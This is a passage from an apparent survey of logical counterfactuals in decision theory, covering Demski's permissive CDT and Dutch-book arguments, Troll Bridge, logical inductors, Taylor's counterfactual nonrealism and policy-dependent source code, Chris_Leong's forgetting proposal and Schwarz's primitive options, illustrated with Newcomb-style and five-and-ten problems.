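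The proposal answers several of the objections well. Differences in labels no longer matter, and nobody has found a mapping to the US economy that an agent could use. Weighting by $r$ makes the advice change gradually. The proposal's author accepts that the advice can even flip twice. An agent facing a good enough simulator takes one box, but an agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation would take one box there and two outside. In Procreation, a man can hardly test a mapping between his decision and one his father made decades ago, so he would probably follow CDT and have no children. But a program that had its parent's source code could test the mapping, so Schwarz's problem would return for that program.

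Bubble sort and quicksort are two methods of putting a list in order, and both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. We can check that they agree on as many lists as we like, but we can't test whether quicksort would also have returned 3, 2, 1 if bubble sort had, because neither method ever returns that list. An agent using p-FDT would hold the agreement fixed and change both outputs. This rule is sensible, but the agent chose it rather than discovering it by testing.

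Partial mappings cause a further difficulty when an agent faces a decision only once. With one input and two possible outputs, some mapping always fits. If the agent takes one box and a coin lands heads, we can pair "one box" with heads. To exclude the coin, the agent has to choose the mapping in advance, test it on other inputs, and assume that it also holds for the new input.

p-FDT restricts the counterlogical without removing it. In step 3, the agent considers what would happen if $f$ returned each action, although $f$ actually returns only one of them. Its author acknowledges that a false supposition of this kind leads to a contradiction if the agent reasons from it for long enough. The remedy is to limit the agent to a fixed set of permitted inferences, in effect intervening on $f$ and its match together. The author expects this to fail against a predictor who rewards the agent for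 taking its second-best option, because the payoff then depends on how the agent ranks its options as well as on which one it takes.

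## Counterlogicals as an agent's own beliefs, learned and tested for coherence

An agent that hasn't yet worked out what $\delta$ outputs can give each possible output a probability and condition on it, as it would with tomorrow's weather. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, because arithmetic already determines the output and the agent just doesn't know it yet. Suppose the agent thinks "one box" and "two boxes" are equally likely and is 99 percent sure that the predictor was right. Conditioning then favors one-boxing, as it does for an EDT agent, and the agent hasn't supposed anything it knows to be false.

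Some researchers therefore treat counterlogicals as part of an agent's beliefs. They ask which of the agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take are reasonable, and set aside the question of what would be true in an impossible situation.

### Prices for unproved statements

Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so it cannot represent logical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) represent it with logical inductors, the market-based algorithms that supplied the expectations of Garrabrant's agent above. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic (PA), and revises these probabilities over time. The sentences include claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

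In the simulated market, a share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the sentence's probability. Simple programs trade the shares while a slow process outputs theorems one by one. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If programs of a certain type always cooperate, a trader that detects this pattern can buy "the next one cooperates" until the price is close to \$1, long before anyone has a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that uses this method to update its confidence that an unfamiliar program will cooperate while the agent is still looking for a proof.

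Once the agent learns that $\delta$ outputs "one box", the price of "two boxes" falls to zero, and conditioning on it gives 0/0 again. The agent could go back to the prices from before it knew. Abram Demski thinks that everyday counterfactuals often work like this. Someone at a picnic who says "if it had rained, we would not have come" is reporting what she would have expected that morning, assuming rain. But he doubts that this directly helps an agent choose. The agent would also have to decide how far back to go, since a logical inductor's early prices can be wildly wrong and its late ones already reflect the answer. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* adds that a logical inductor, unlike a Bayesian agent, has no prior to return to.

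### Coherent beliefs about untaken actions

Demski proposed another approach in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), which draws on discussions with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. He compares counterfactuals with probabilities. Under the axioms of probability, someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70 percent chance must give no rain 30 percent, but the axioms don't determine how likely rain is. Demski thinks that people trying to invent these axioms would have gone wrong if they had worried too much about which beliefs are objectively correct. On what he calls the subjective theory of counterfactuals, a wide range of counterlogical beliefs can be rational, and the task is to find the few constraints that all of them must satisfy.

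The inferential theory is stricter because it requires an agent to reason about an action exactly as it would about new information. An EDT agent does this by conditioning on the action, and a proof-based UDT agent does it by considering what it could prove with the action as an extra axiom.

Demski calls the least demanding version of the subjective theory permissive CDT. (He uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates actions with counterfactuals, so FDT counts too.) Write $C(A \mid B)$ for "if $B$ were the case, $A$ would be". Permissive CDT takes this conditional as basic instead of defining it, and has one firm axiom:

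$$C(A \mid B) \wedge B \to A$$

In words, if $A$ would be true if $B$ were true, and $B$ is true, then $A$ is true. Suppose an agent believes that if it took both boxes, it would get \$1,001,000. If it takes both and finds \$1,000, it has refuted that belief. Actions are convenient antecedents because an agent can make them true to test its beliefs about what would follow. Permissive CDT doesn't force the agent to experiment, though. The agent takes whichever action looks best, and sometimes an action looks best because of the information it would provide.

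The axiom doesn't constrain the conditional when $B$ is false. Demski allows further axioms only if they are weak enough for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem to remain rational. Permissive CDT is therefore nearly as liberal as the unrestricted impossible-worlds models, in which any set of counterfactuals can be true. Demski describes it in detail because he thinks it is plausible but wrong.

### A series of losing bets

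His main argument against it is a Dutch book, a series of bets that someone accepts one at a time because each looks favorable, but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have long used Dutch books to defend the axioms of probability.

An early version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses a problem called Death in Damascus. The agent can stay in Damascus or run to another city, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted it would choose. He predicts perfectly. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. As soon as it leans toward one city, the other looks safer, so it ends up choosing each with probability one half and expects an even chance of escape. If it conditioned on its choice, it would expect to die either way. A bookie can exploit the difference:

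1. As the agent chooses, the bookie offers it a ticket for 1 unit that pays 3 if it survives. By the agent's causal expectations, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent buys it.
2. Immediately after the choice, the bookie offers 0.5 for the ticket. The agent is no longer deciding, so it now uses its ordinary beliefs, which imply that it will die. It sells.
3. The agent has lost 0.5, whichever city it is in.

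Demski later reversed the order, so that the first bet comes before the decision. This version applies to any action with positive probability whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds \$1, the opaque one holds \$10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. An agent who follows CDT's advice about bets might think she is equally likely to take one box or two. If she conditions on taking both boxes, she expects \$1. If she causally supposes that she takes both, she expects \$1 + 0.5 × \$10 = \$6.

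1. Before she decides, the bookie offers her a contract. If she takes both boxes, he will pay her \$6 minus whatever the boxes contain, and if she takes one box, the contract is void. She expects it to pay \$5 if she takes both boxes, which has probability one half, so it is worth \$2.50 to her. She buys it for \$2.
2. While she is deciding, the bookie offers to buy it back for \$1. When she considers taking both boxes, she causally expects them to contain \$6, so the contract seems to be worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if she takes one box. CDT therefore advises her to sell whichever option she chooses.
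3. She has lost \$1 for certain.

She learned nothing between the two offers. She valued the contract by her conditional expectation the first time and by her causal expectation the second time. If the two expectations had been equal, the contract would have been worth nothing to her both times. Demski concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book.

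A defender of CDT could reply that a real CDT agent knows it will take both boxes. It expects the opaque box to be empty, so its causal expectation for two-boxing is also \$1. It disagrees with EDT only about one-boxing, which has probability zero, and it won't pay anything for a contract it is sure will be void. Demski answers that CDT is meant as advice for everyone, including people who aren't sure what they will do. This is a reasonable standard for a theory of good advice, but it means the argument doesn't constrain what an agent believes about an action it has proved it won't take, which is the case where agents most need counterlogicals.

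The argument also gets weaker as an action becomes less likely. If the chance of two-boxing were one in a million, the contract would be worth only five millionths of a dollar. One critic adds that it matters where the chance comes from. If an agent takes an action only when a random mechanism forces it to, selling the contract back may be no mistake, because the contract is valuable only when the mechanism overrides the agent's choice. Demski accepts that such an agent can avoid the loss, but still objects that following CDT's advice leads to the loss.

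### Troll Bridge

If the two expectations should be equal, an agent could use conditional expectations for everything, as EDT does. Demski rejects this because of a problem called Troll Bridge, which builds on results by Eisenstat.

An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for not crossing. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the bridge blows up if PA, which the agent reasons with, is inconsistent.

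```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    return 0
```

Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, and if it is, crossing is safe. Let the agent be proof-based UDT, which looks for a way to get 10, then 0, then −10, and at each stage considers crossing before staying. As we saw, this design avoids the error in the five-and-ten problem. Let $Q$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

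1. Suppose that PA proves $Q$ and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0. (The search never gets as far as −10, because PA can prove from the code of U that staying pays 0.)
3. PA therefore proves that crossing pays two different amounts, and so that the agent doesn't cross.
4. By explosion, PA also proves that crossing pays 10. This is the first proof the search looks for, so PA can verify that the search finds it and that the agent crosses.
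5. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves $Q$, then $Q$ is true. PA can reproduce this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves $Q$.

Unless PA is inconsistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. It finds a proof that staying yields 0, so it stays.

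Staying is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent could never have proved that crossing is safe. But the agent's reason for staying seems wrong. It has proved that if it crossed, the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

With probabilities, refusing to cross becomes a mistake. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and takes the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, staying if there is a tie. To avoid conditional probabilities of the form 0/0, it also follows a version of Nesov's rule and immediately takes any action that has probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

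Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, but it crosses anyway. Since it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, it must have crossed because of the rule, not because crossing looked better. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent does get −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

This differs from merely fearing that one's logic is unsound. An agent that gave probability $p$ to crossing for a bad reason would expect

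$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$$

from crossing, and would cross if $p$ were less than one half. With $p = 0.001$, it would expect 9.98. The agent in Troll Bridge stays whatever $p$ is, because it has a proof of the worst outcome and so never weighs the risk. Even if the explosion cost only a millionth of a unit, it would stay, because that is still worse than 0.

Demski counts a problem as a real Troll Bridge only if it stops an agent from crossing whatever the agent's initial beliefs. A troll that punishes only random exploration doesn't meet this condition for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent may never learn to cross if it starts out pessimistic, but if it starts out optimistic, it crosses every time and keeps getting 10.

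One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its logic is consistent. But only an inconsistent logic proves its own consistency, so the agent had better not cross. Demski agrees that this isn't obviously pathological, but he compares it to a chess player rejecting a move because she would have to be insane to make it and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. She should instead work out what the move leads to on the board. He also sees a close resemblance to the smoking lesion problem, with inconsistency as the lesion. Inconsistency would both make the agent cross and make the bridge blow up, so the agent avoids crossing for the same reason that an EDT agent avoids smoking.

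An agent could escape the argument by being slightly unsure of what it has proved. Demski finds this unprincipled. If an agent prices a proved sentence at 95 cents, anyone can buy a share from it and make 5 cents, so the agent has good reason to become more certain, and once it does, it stops crossing.

### Equal in fact but not by definition

Demski's solution requires the two expectations to be equal in the agent's actual situation, but not in every situation it reasons about. The agent bases its choice on its counterfactual expectations, which happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying.

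To repeat the argument, suppose that the agent crosses and can prove that crossing yields −10. Its *conditional* expectation for crossing is now −10, but its *counterfactual* expectation can stay at 10 despite the proof. So the agent may have crossed because crossing looked better. That isn't a bad reason, so in that case the troll leaves the bridge alone. It no longer follows that crossing yields −10, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the agent doesn't get its proof. Without the proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations then agree, and a bookie has nothing to exploit, because they differ only in the supposed case, which never occurs.

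A troll could instead punish agents whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would blow up the bridge under anyone who doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT agents don't cross. Nobody could get across, so not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

The expectations also can't be equal by definition for a reason that has nothing to do with trolls. Let $T$ again be "my algorithm outputs *two boxes*", and let $F$ be "the opaque box is full". If $C(F \mid T)$ is a sentence with a probability of its own, and this probability always equals $P(F \mid T)$, then

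$$\begin{aligned} P(F \mid T) &= P(C(F \mid T)) \\ &= P(C(F \mid T) \mid F)\,P(F) + P(C(F \mid T) \mid \neg F)\,P(\neg F) \\ &= P(F \mid T \wedge F)\,P(F) + P(F \mid T \wedge \neg F)\,P(\neg F) \\ &= 1 \times P(F) + 0 \times P(\neg F) = P(F) \end{aligned}$$

The box would be as likely to be full given two-boxing as it is overall, which is absurd if the predictor is any good. Demski mentioned a calculation like this in the discussion of his post as a threat to his hope that the probability of a counterfactual would behave like a conditional probability. But the third line assumes that the equality would still hold after the agent learned $F$ or its negation. If we require equality only for the agent's actual beliefs, this proof fails in much the same way as the one about the bridge.

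Demski wants a theory he calls restrictive CDT. Its axioms would have to be strong enough that the agent's counterfactual expectations come to match its conditional ones as it gains experience, but weak enough that the agent can prove "if $B$ then $A$" without having to accept $C(A \mid B)$. Non-vacuists accept a similar loss when they give up closure. Demski described the problem of counterfactuals as mostly settled apart from some mathematics, but he hasn't found these axioms, so the theory itself is still undefined.

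One commenter doubted that only formal details were missing. The agent's counterfactual reasoning might follow some system X of its own. A troll could then blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, and if X resembles PA closely enough, the original argument works inside X. Demski agreed that X would have to be very weak. He also conceded that an agent with the wrong initial beliefs might still refuse to cross. He wanted to define rationality broadly enough to permit crossing, and had no proposal for showing that refusing is irrational.

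Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) comes closer to a working algorithm. In this version, crossing pays 1 and staying pays 0.5, but the troll acts when the agent crosses as a random experiment, and only then does crossing pay 0. Diffractor adds a wealthy trader, the enforcer, to the agent's logical inductor. The enforcer buys shares in "crossing succeeds" whenever they cost less than 51 cents, which keeps crossing more attractive than staying. Its opponents have to sell it shares at or below 51 cents, and those shares nearly always turn out to be worth \$1, so the opponents should run out of money first.

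In a standard logical inductor, a proof that the agent doesn't cross would let another trader make an enormous risk-free bet and overwhelm the enforcer. Diffractor prevents this by limiting how many shares a trader can move at once. One step of the argument remains unproved, and the construction is described in the post as "horribly hacky". The agent crosses because its designer knew that crossing was a good idea and gave most of the money to a trader with that opinion.

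### An action the agent never takes

Agents might learn the right counterfactuals from experience, so that nobody has to supply them. Demski tests this with a permissive CDT agent that repeatedly plays the small version of Newcomb's problem. The agent's market contains two hypotheses about what each choice would pay. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes one box.

| Hypothesis | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes |
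|---|---|---|
| Physical: the prediction stays fixed | $10q$ | $1 + 10q$ |
| Logical: the prediction changes with the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose $q$ is one half and traders who believe the physical hypothesis dominate the market. The market's expected payoff is then \$5 for one box and \$6 for both. The agent takes one box and gets \$10, as the logical hypothesis implies. Traders who believe that hypothesis should profit.

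But the market also has a price for what both boxes would have paid. The agent now knows that it took one box, so the physical hypothesis implies that both boxes would have paid \$11, and this price rises from \$6 to \$11. A trader who bet on the logical hypothesis by buying a share in the one-box payoff and selling a share in the two-box payoff gains \$5 on the first and loses \$5 on the second. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader again gains \$5 and loses \$5. Betting on the logical hypothesis therefore never makes a net profit, even though the hypothesis is right about the chosen action every time.

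Demski isn't certain that the physical hypothesis survives. A commenter argued that the result depends on how the market prices an option nobody took, and that opponents of the hypothesis would profit if that price didn't change. Demski answered that he had tried and failed to show that the hypothesis would lose out.

Eisenstat at one point defended the agent by arguing that it might suspect the predictor fills the opaque box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. Experiments can't refute this suspicion. Demski replies that this doesn't justify a learning rule that favors the physical hypothesis forever, because such a rule also stops agents from learning things they could easily find out by experiment.

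An obvious remedy is to cancel bets about actions the agent doesn't take. Each round would then settle only the bets on the chosen action, and supporters of the logical hypothesis would steadily gain. But such bets lead to ordinary conditional probabilities, which respond to proofs in the way that causes trouble in Troll Bridge. Demski suggests making the conditional bet a basic kind of contract whose price doesn't automatically follow such proofs. That would mean giving up the standard formula $P(A \mid B) = P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$ even when $P(B)$ isn't zero. He hasn't worked out how these contracts would function in a logical inductor, and said one attempt sounded like a huge hack.

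Canceling bets also brings back the problem of Garrabrant's rich trader, whose bet against the \$10 bill is never settled. A false belief about an untaken action can therefore survive under either arrangement, because bets that stand are valued according to the prevailing opinion, and traders who are wrong lose no money on bets the market cancels.

Demski answers that a farsighted agent would try such an action. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the \$10 bill pays \$10 and a 90 percent chance that it pays nothing. Trying it once costs \$4 on average, because the agent expects \$1 instead of \$5. If the experiment succeeds, the agent gains an extra \$5 in every later round, so the expected gain is 50 cents per later round. The experiment is therefore worth it if more than eight rounds follow. Demski conjectures that counterfactual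 and conditional expectations will converge for this reason, provided the agent cares enough about the future and doesn't think the action might be a disaster.

These conditions exclude some important cases. If the rich trader has driven the probability of a \$10 payoff down to zero, no number of remaining rounds makes the experiment worthwhile. An agent that faces a decision only once has no later rounds in which to use what it learns. And some actions are too dangerous to try even once, which is also a problem for random exploration. Demski suggests that humans could sometimes supply the missing feedback by telling an agent when its expectations about an untaken action look badly wrong, though the agent would then depend on the humans' counterfactuals.

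Even a successful experiment doesn't directly test a counterlogical. If an agent takes one box in round 17 and both boxes in round 18, it has observed $\delta$ on two different inputs. To infer what would have happened if $\delta$ had returned "two boxes" in round 17, it must assume the rounds are alike in the relevant respects. People make the same assumption whenever they learn from experience, and it is usually reasonable. But the assumption is false if the predictor treats experiments differently from ordinary choices.

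*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that face decision problems repeatedly and can't do all the relevant calculations. Roughly, it counts an agent as rational if the agent keeps testing hypotheses about how to get high rewards and follows the ones that yield the rewards they predict. Such an agent learns from the rewards it receives when it follows a hypothesis, so it doesn't need to know what reward an untaken action would have brought.

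In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to conditional expectations. They ask when an agent would not want to modify itself, and sketch proofs for agents that evaluate an action by conditioning their original beliefs on "I do $a$". From outside, this sentence is either a tautology or a contradiction, depending on what the agent does. They point out that it is neither for the agent itself, as long as the agent doesn't already know the details of its own policy. An agent has the same freedom to consider different actions before it works out what $\delta$ outputs, but not if its original beliefs already include a proof of its choice.

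## Proposals to choose without counterlogicals

Some researchers want agents to choose without supposing anything logically impossible. This section compares their proposals using one example, a program that can read its own code and has to choose between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. Its code takes the \$10. To see that this is the better choice, the agent needs some view of what would happen if it took the \$5. The obvious approach is to suppose that the same code returns "five", but that contradicts arithmetic.

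### No fact about the other bill

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, proposes two alternatives. The first is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before acting, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can work out what each action would imply, given its beliefs, and choose the one that guarantees the most utility.

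In *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, Taylor applies this rule to the two bills. The agent believes that it runs on a computer C, so C selects whatever it selects, and that C controls which bill it gets. It follows that the agent gets \$5 if it selects the \$5 and \$10 if it selects the \$10, so it takes the \$10. These are material conditionals about an undecided action, and the agent never has to suppose that C's program returns something it doesn't return.

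But our agent can read its code before it acts. If it proves which bill it will take, every conditional about the other bill becomes true, and the errors of the five-and-ten problem can return. Taylor later added a note acknowledging this. The rule closely resembles proof-based UDT and needs similar protection, such as Nesov's rule of playing chicken with the universe. That protection causes problems in Troll Bridge.

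Taylor also built a model that keeps the agent from using this knowledge too early. It uses linear logic, in which assumptions work like money: a vending machine turns a dollar into a candy bar, and then the dollar is gone. The agent has two rules, where ⊗ joins things that it has at the same time:

$$\text{Start} \to \text{End} \otimes \text{Five} \qquad\qquad \text{Start} \to \text{End} \otimes \text{Ten}$$

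Each rule uses up "Start". The agent can therefore prove that it can reach the end with the \$5, or with the \$10, but it can carry out only one of these plans. Two further rules let the agent conclude that its program returns "five" once it has taken the \$5, and likewise for the \$10. These rules allow inference only from the action to the output, so both plans stay open until the agent acts.

Taylor notes that this wouldn't work if the program had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run the program to the end and do the opposite. If the agent did learn in advance that its program returns "five", it could plan to take the \$10, derive a contradiction, and from that prove that it gets a million dollars. An agent that looks for the best guaranteed outcome would then take the \$10, so what it had learned would be false. This is essentially Benson-Tilsen's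 solution. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the trouble arises only because people use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. That diagnosis seems right, but a nonrealist thinks there is no counterfactual "if" to use instead.

Nonrealism also causes a problem when someone judges a choice afterwards. Suppose another program takes the \$5, and an observer has read its code. She knows that it was always going to take the \$5, so for her every conditional about its taking the \$10 is true, and she can't use these conditionals to show that it lost \$5 by choosing badly. Taylor calls this a problem of global accounting, since agents with different knowledge will disagree about which actions are good. The observer can't compare the two actions because she knows more, which counts against one reader's reply that the agent who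 knows more is more right.

### A different choice would mean different code

Taylor's second alternative, policy-dependent source code, drops the assumption that the agent would have had the same code. The same code can't produce two different policies, so an agent that took the \$5 would have been running different code, and would have seen that code when it looked. This extends the *de dicto* supposition to what the agent reads about itself.

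Let A be the code that takes the \$10 and B the code that takes the \$5. To evaluate taking the \$5, the agent supposes that its code is B. It would then read B, take the \$5 and have \$5, so taking the \$10 is better. A proof that A takes the \$10 doesn't interfere with this evaluation, because it shows only that an agent taking the \$5 isn't running A. Spurious proofs therefore don't prevent the agent from evaluating the \$5, and the agent doesn't need Nesov's rule.

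The agent still has to decide what B is. Taylor agrees that B isn't uniquely determined, but thinks this doesn't matter in most decision problems. One reader suggested that B could be code identical to A except that it takes the \$5 in this situation, which resembles the function $f'$ that Chris_Leong would substitute for $f$. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea, but warned that a troll could punish an agent for inserting special cases into its code.

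If the agent had B, its programmers must have typed B, so something about them was different too. Taylor accepts that such differences trace back to something like different initial conditions, random events or laws of physics. Demski objected that the resulting worlds may be too unlike ours to be useful. Suppose the agent has faced the two bills many times and has learned that the \$10 bill always pays more. A world where its code makes it take the \$5 despite this experience might be one where this problem hardly ever comes up, and where the \$5 bill is likely to pay \$100. The agent might then take the \$5 because of what it would be worth in that world, even though the agent doesn't live there.

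Taylor replied that FDT's supposition is even stranger, because it requires the agent to imagine that correctly maximizing money leads to taking the \$5. It is easier to imagine an agent that wants something else or that doesn't maximize anything.

Demski then made the objection more specific with a series of programs that have built-in exceptions. Program $N$ takes the \$5 if at least $N$ rounds have passed and it has taken the \$5 in at most $1/N$ of them. If one in ten of these programs lives in a world much richer than ours, then by about $N = 10$ there is probably a program in a rich world that has behaved just like the agent so far and is about to take the \$5. If the agent also takes the \$5, it can keep believing that it might be that program. It has then taken the \$5 too often for the exception to apply, so it goes back to the \$10 until the exception applies again. It therefore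 never learns to take the \$10 more than about 90 percent of the time.

Demski admitted that this argument was loose. Taylor thought the problem resembled the smoking lesion, because an unusual choice is evidence about the kind of process that produced the agent. He expected the approach to have a lot in common with EDT. Taylor has since become less confident in policy-dependent source code, partly because it needs a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

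### Forgetting until both bills are possible

Chris_Leong proposes that an agent set aside some of what it knows about itself. Each consistent model that remains is an alternative, and the agent compares them.

*5-and-10* shows what can go wrong if the agent forgets too little. An agent that knows it maximizes money supposes that it chooses the \$5, concludes that \$5 must be more than \$10, and takes the \$5. In Chris_Leong's solution, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the \$5 with some probability $p$. Its expected payoff is then

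$$5p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 5p$$

which is highest when $p$ is 0. The agent takes the \$10 without having to explore at random or suppose anything contradictory. Chris_Leong regards rules like Nesov's as tricks that let an agent act as if it had forgotten something.

With the two bills, it is fairly clear what to forget. If the agent also forgot that each bill pays its face value, it would have no basis for choosing. Newcomb's problem is harder. Suppose the agent knows that its code takes one box, that the predictor predicted this, and that she is never wrong. The second and third facts imply the first, so forgetting only the first doesn't help. If the agent also forgets the prediction, the opaque box is empty in the model where it takes both boxes, and one-boxing is better. If it instead forgets that the predictor is never wrong, the opaque box is full in either case, and two-boxing is better.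 Each way of forgetting leaves a consistent model of each choice, so consistency doesn't determine whether to follow FDT or CDT.

A reader of Chris_Leong's post objected that forgetting has too many free parameters to simplify the problem much. Saying we could solve logical counterfactuals if we had a rule for forgetting is like saying we could solve decision theory if we had logical counterfactuals. Chris_Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters, and that with a suitable rule the counterfactuals would at least be consistent. Consistency would be an advantage, but nobody has found a suitable rule.

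The same reader described a predictor who cooks only meals she knows her guest will eat. If she serves a meal the guest dislikes, he can infer that he will eat it, so eating is the only option consistent with what he knows. But he would do better to be someone who refuses such meals, because the predictor would then never cook them. Chris_Leong handles cases like this by treating the situation as an input. A program can have a definite response to an input that represents a disliked meal, even if that response ensures that nobody ever serves one.

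In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, however, Chris_Leong's original approach required an agent that sees the million to forget having seen it. *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* calls this step shaky and concludes that it isn't the best way to frame the problem.

In a more recent proposal, agents think about actions they don't take as if someone else were taking them. A cook is nearly certain that she won't put her hand on a hot stove, but she has a good idea of what would happen if she did, which is why she is careful. People also predict how others will behave, and how they themselves will be at other times, as when they set an alarm clock by guessing how sleepy they will be. An agent could use the same ability to predict that a stranger who took the \$5 would end up with \$5, and so take the \$10 instead.

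This works only if the agent's model of the stranger leaves out some of the agent's own code, because an exact copy would take the \$10. The agent therefore still has to choose what to leave out. The proposal postpones the problem, as its author acknowledges, since no one has explained how an agent comes to treat something as external.

### Options that describe nothing

Any description of an action may conflict with what the agent knows about itself, so perhaps options shouldn't be descriptions. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) reaches the same conclusion from a different problem. If someone finds a berry that could be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry, "I eat a blueberry" can't be one of her options, because its expected utility would ignore the risk of poisoning. Options must therefore leave out facts the agent is unsure of, but they must also distinguish everything she can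 do. A marksman, for example, can choose among thousands of slightly different ways to hold his rifle, most of which he couldn't describe.

Schwarz proposes giving each option a label with no descriptive content. Suppose a robot's decision process can bring about a control state $X$, such as a signal to its motors. Schwarz adds a primitive element $X^*$ to the things the robot assigns probabilities to. $X^*$ has no logical connection to any statement about the motors, the code or the rest of the world. The robot learns from experience what tends to follow when it chooses $X^*$, perhaps that it moves left 80 percent of the time and stays where it is the other 20 percent.

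Let $F^*$ and $T^*$ be the options that usually leave our agent with the \$5 and the \$10, respectively. If each works 98 percent of the time and otherwise yields nothing, $F^*$ is worth \$4.90 and $T^*$ \$9.80, so the agent chooses $T^*$. The agent may also prove from its code that it will send the signal for taking the \$10. Choosing $F^*$ doesn't contradict this proof, because $F^*$ doesn't describe a signal.

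The proof can still cause trouble. Suppose the agent is certain that it will end up with \$10. Conditioning on $F^*$ can't reduce that certainty if $F^*$ has any positive probability, so $F^*$ and $T^*$ both seem to be worth \$10. To see a difference, the agent has to rely on what it has learned about $F^*$ in general and ignore what it has proved about the present case.

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz gives a reason for ignoring what would have caused a choice. Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but this is no reason to hire it. People evaluate options by their consequences and don't ask what would have caused them. Schwarz suggests designing robots to do the same, by giving them information about the likely effects of each option but none about its causes. To the robot, its options would then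 look like interventions from outside the world. Schwarz thinks this picture is false for both people and robots but may be the most workable one available.

It is hard to replace this fiction with something true, even without counterlogicals. Schwarz imagines Jocasta, who believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. When asked whether it does, she truthfully answers "yes". Suppose she had answered "no". If we keep the past fixed, the laws must be different, so "no" would also have been true. If we keep the laws fixed, the past must be different, and the same problem arises when someone asks her about a past event that would have been different. We would like to keep both fixed, but then she can't answer "no". So we can't hold fixed everything that her choice doesn't affect, even though answering "no" wouldn't contradict any law of arithmetic.

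### The kidnapper and the parents

Some people doubt that a theory of agents can do without counterfactuals, because game theory depends on them. Players' choices often depend on what they would do in situations that never arise, which game theorists call "off the path of play".

One commenter on LessWrong describes a kidnapper who threatens to shoot a child unless the parents pay a ransom. The parents are going to pay, but to decide this they need beliefs about what would happen if they didn't. The kidnapper also has to consider what the parents would do before acting. If all of them are deterministic physical systems, only one course of events can happen.

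Suppose that losing the child would be 1,000 times as bad for the parents as paying. Let $q$ be the probability that the kidnapper would shoot if they refused. They pay if $q$ is above 0.001, which makes the kidnapping worthwhile for him. If everyone knows that $q$ is zero, the parents would refuse, so he has nothing to gain and doesn't kidnap the child. The parents never actually refuse in either case, so nobody sees how he would respond, but $q$ still determines what happens.

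Another commenter objected that these are possible futures and not counterfactuals, since the parents haven't decided yet. A nonrealist could say the same. This view works while the parents are undecided, but in an equilibrium the players know one another's strategies. If everyone is certain the parents will pay, then refusing has probability zero, and conditioning on it gives 0/0.

If the kidnapper is a program, though, the parents don't need a counterlogical to find out how he would respond. His code has a definite output for the input "no ransom", even if he never receives that input. Taylor counts this as an ordinary fact of logic. Demski thinks that a nonrealist who relies on such facts has accepted some counterfactuals, because claims about the output can be true or false whether or not the input ever occurs. So the argument from game theory shows that players need to know how others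 would respond to actions nobody takes, but not that doing so always requires supposing something impossible.

The impossibility returns if the kidnapper has read the parents' code and proved that they will pay, because the input "no ransom" then contradicts what he has proved. If he reasons with material conditionals, he can derive both that shooting would make him rich and that releasing the child would. The parents can still look up his response in his code, but he has no sound basis for choosing it. The parents also still have to suppose that they refuse, which is a counterlogical too if they know their own code.

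### Different advice

All of these proposals can recommend the \$10 bill, but they disagree about harder problems. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent \$1,000,000, provided she predicted that it would pay after heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 10 = 499{,}995$$

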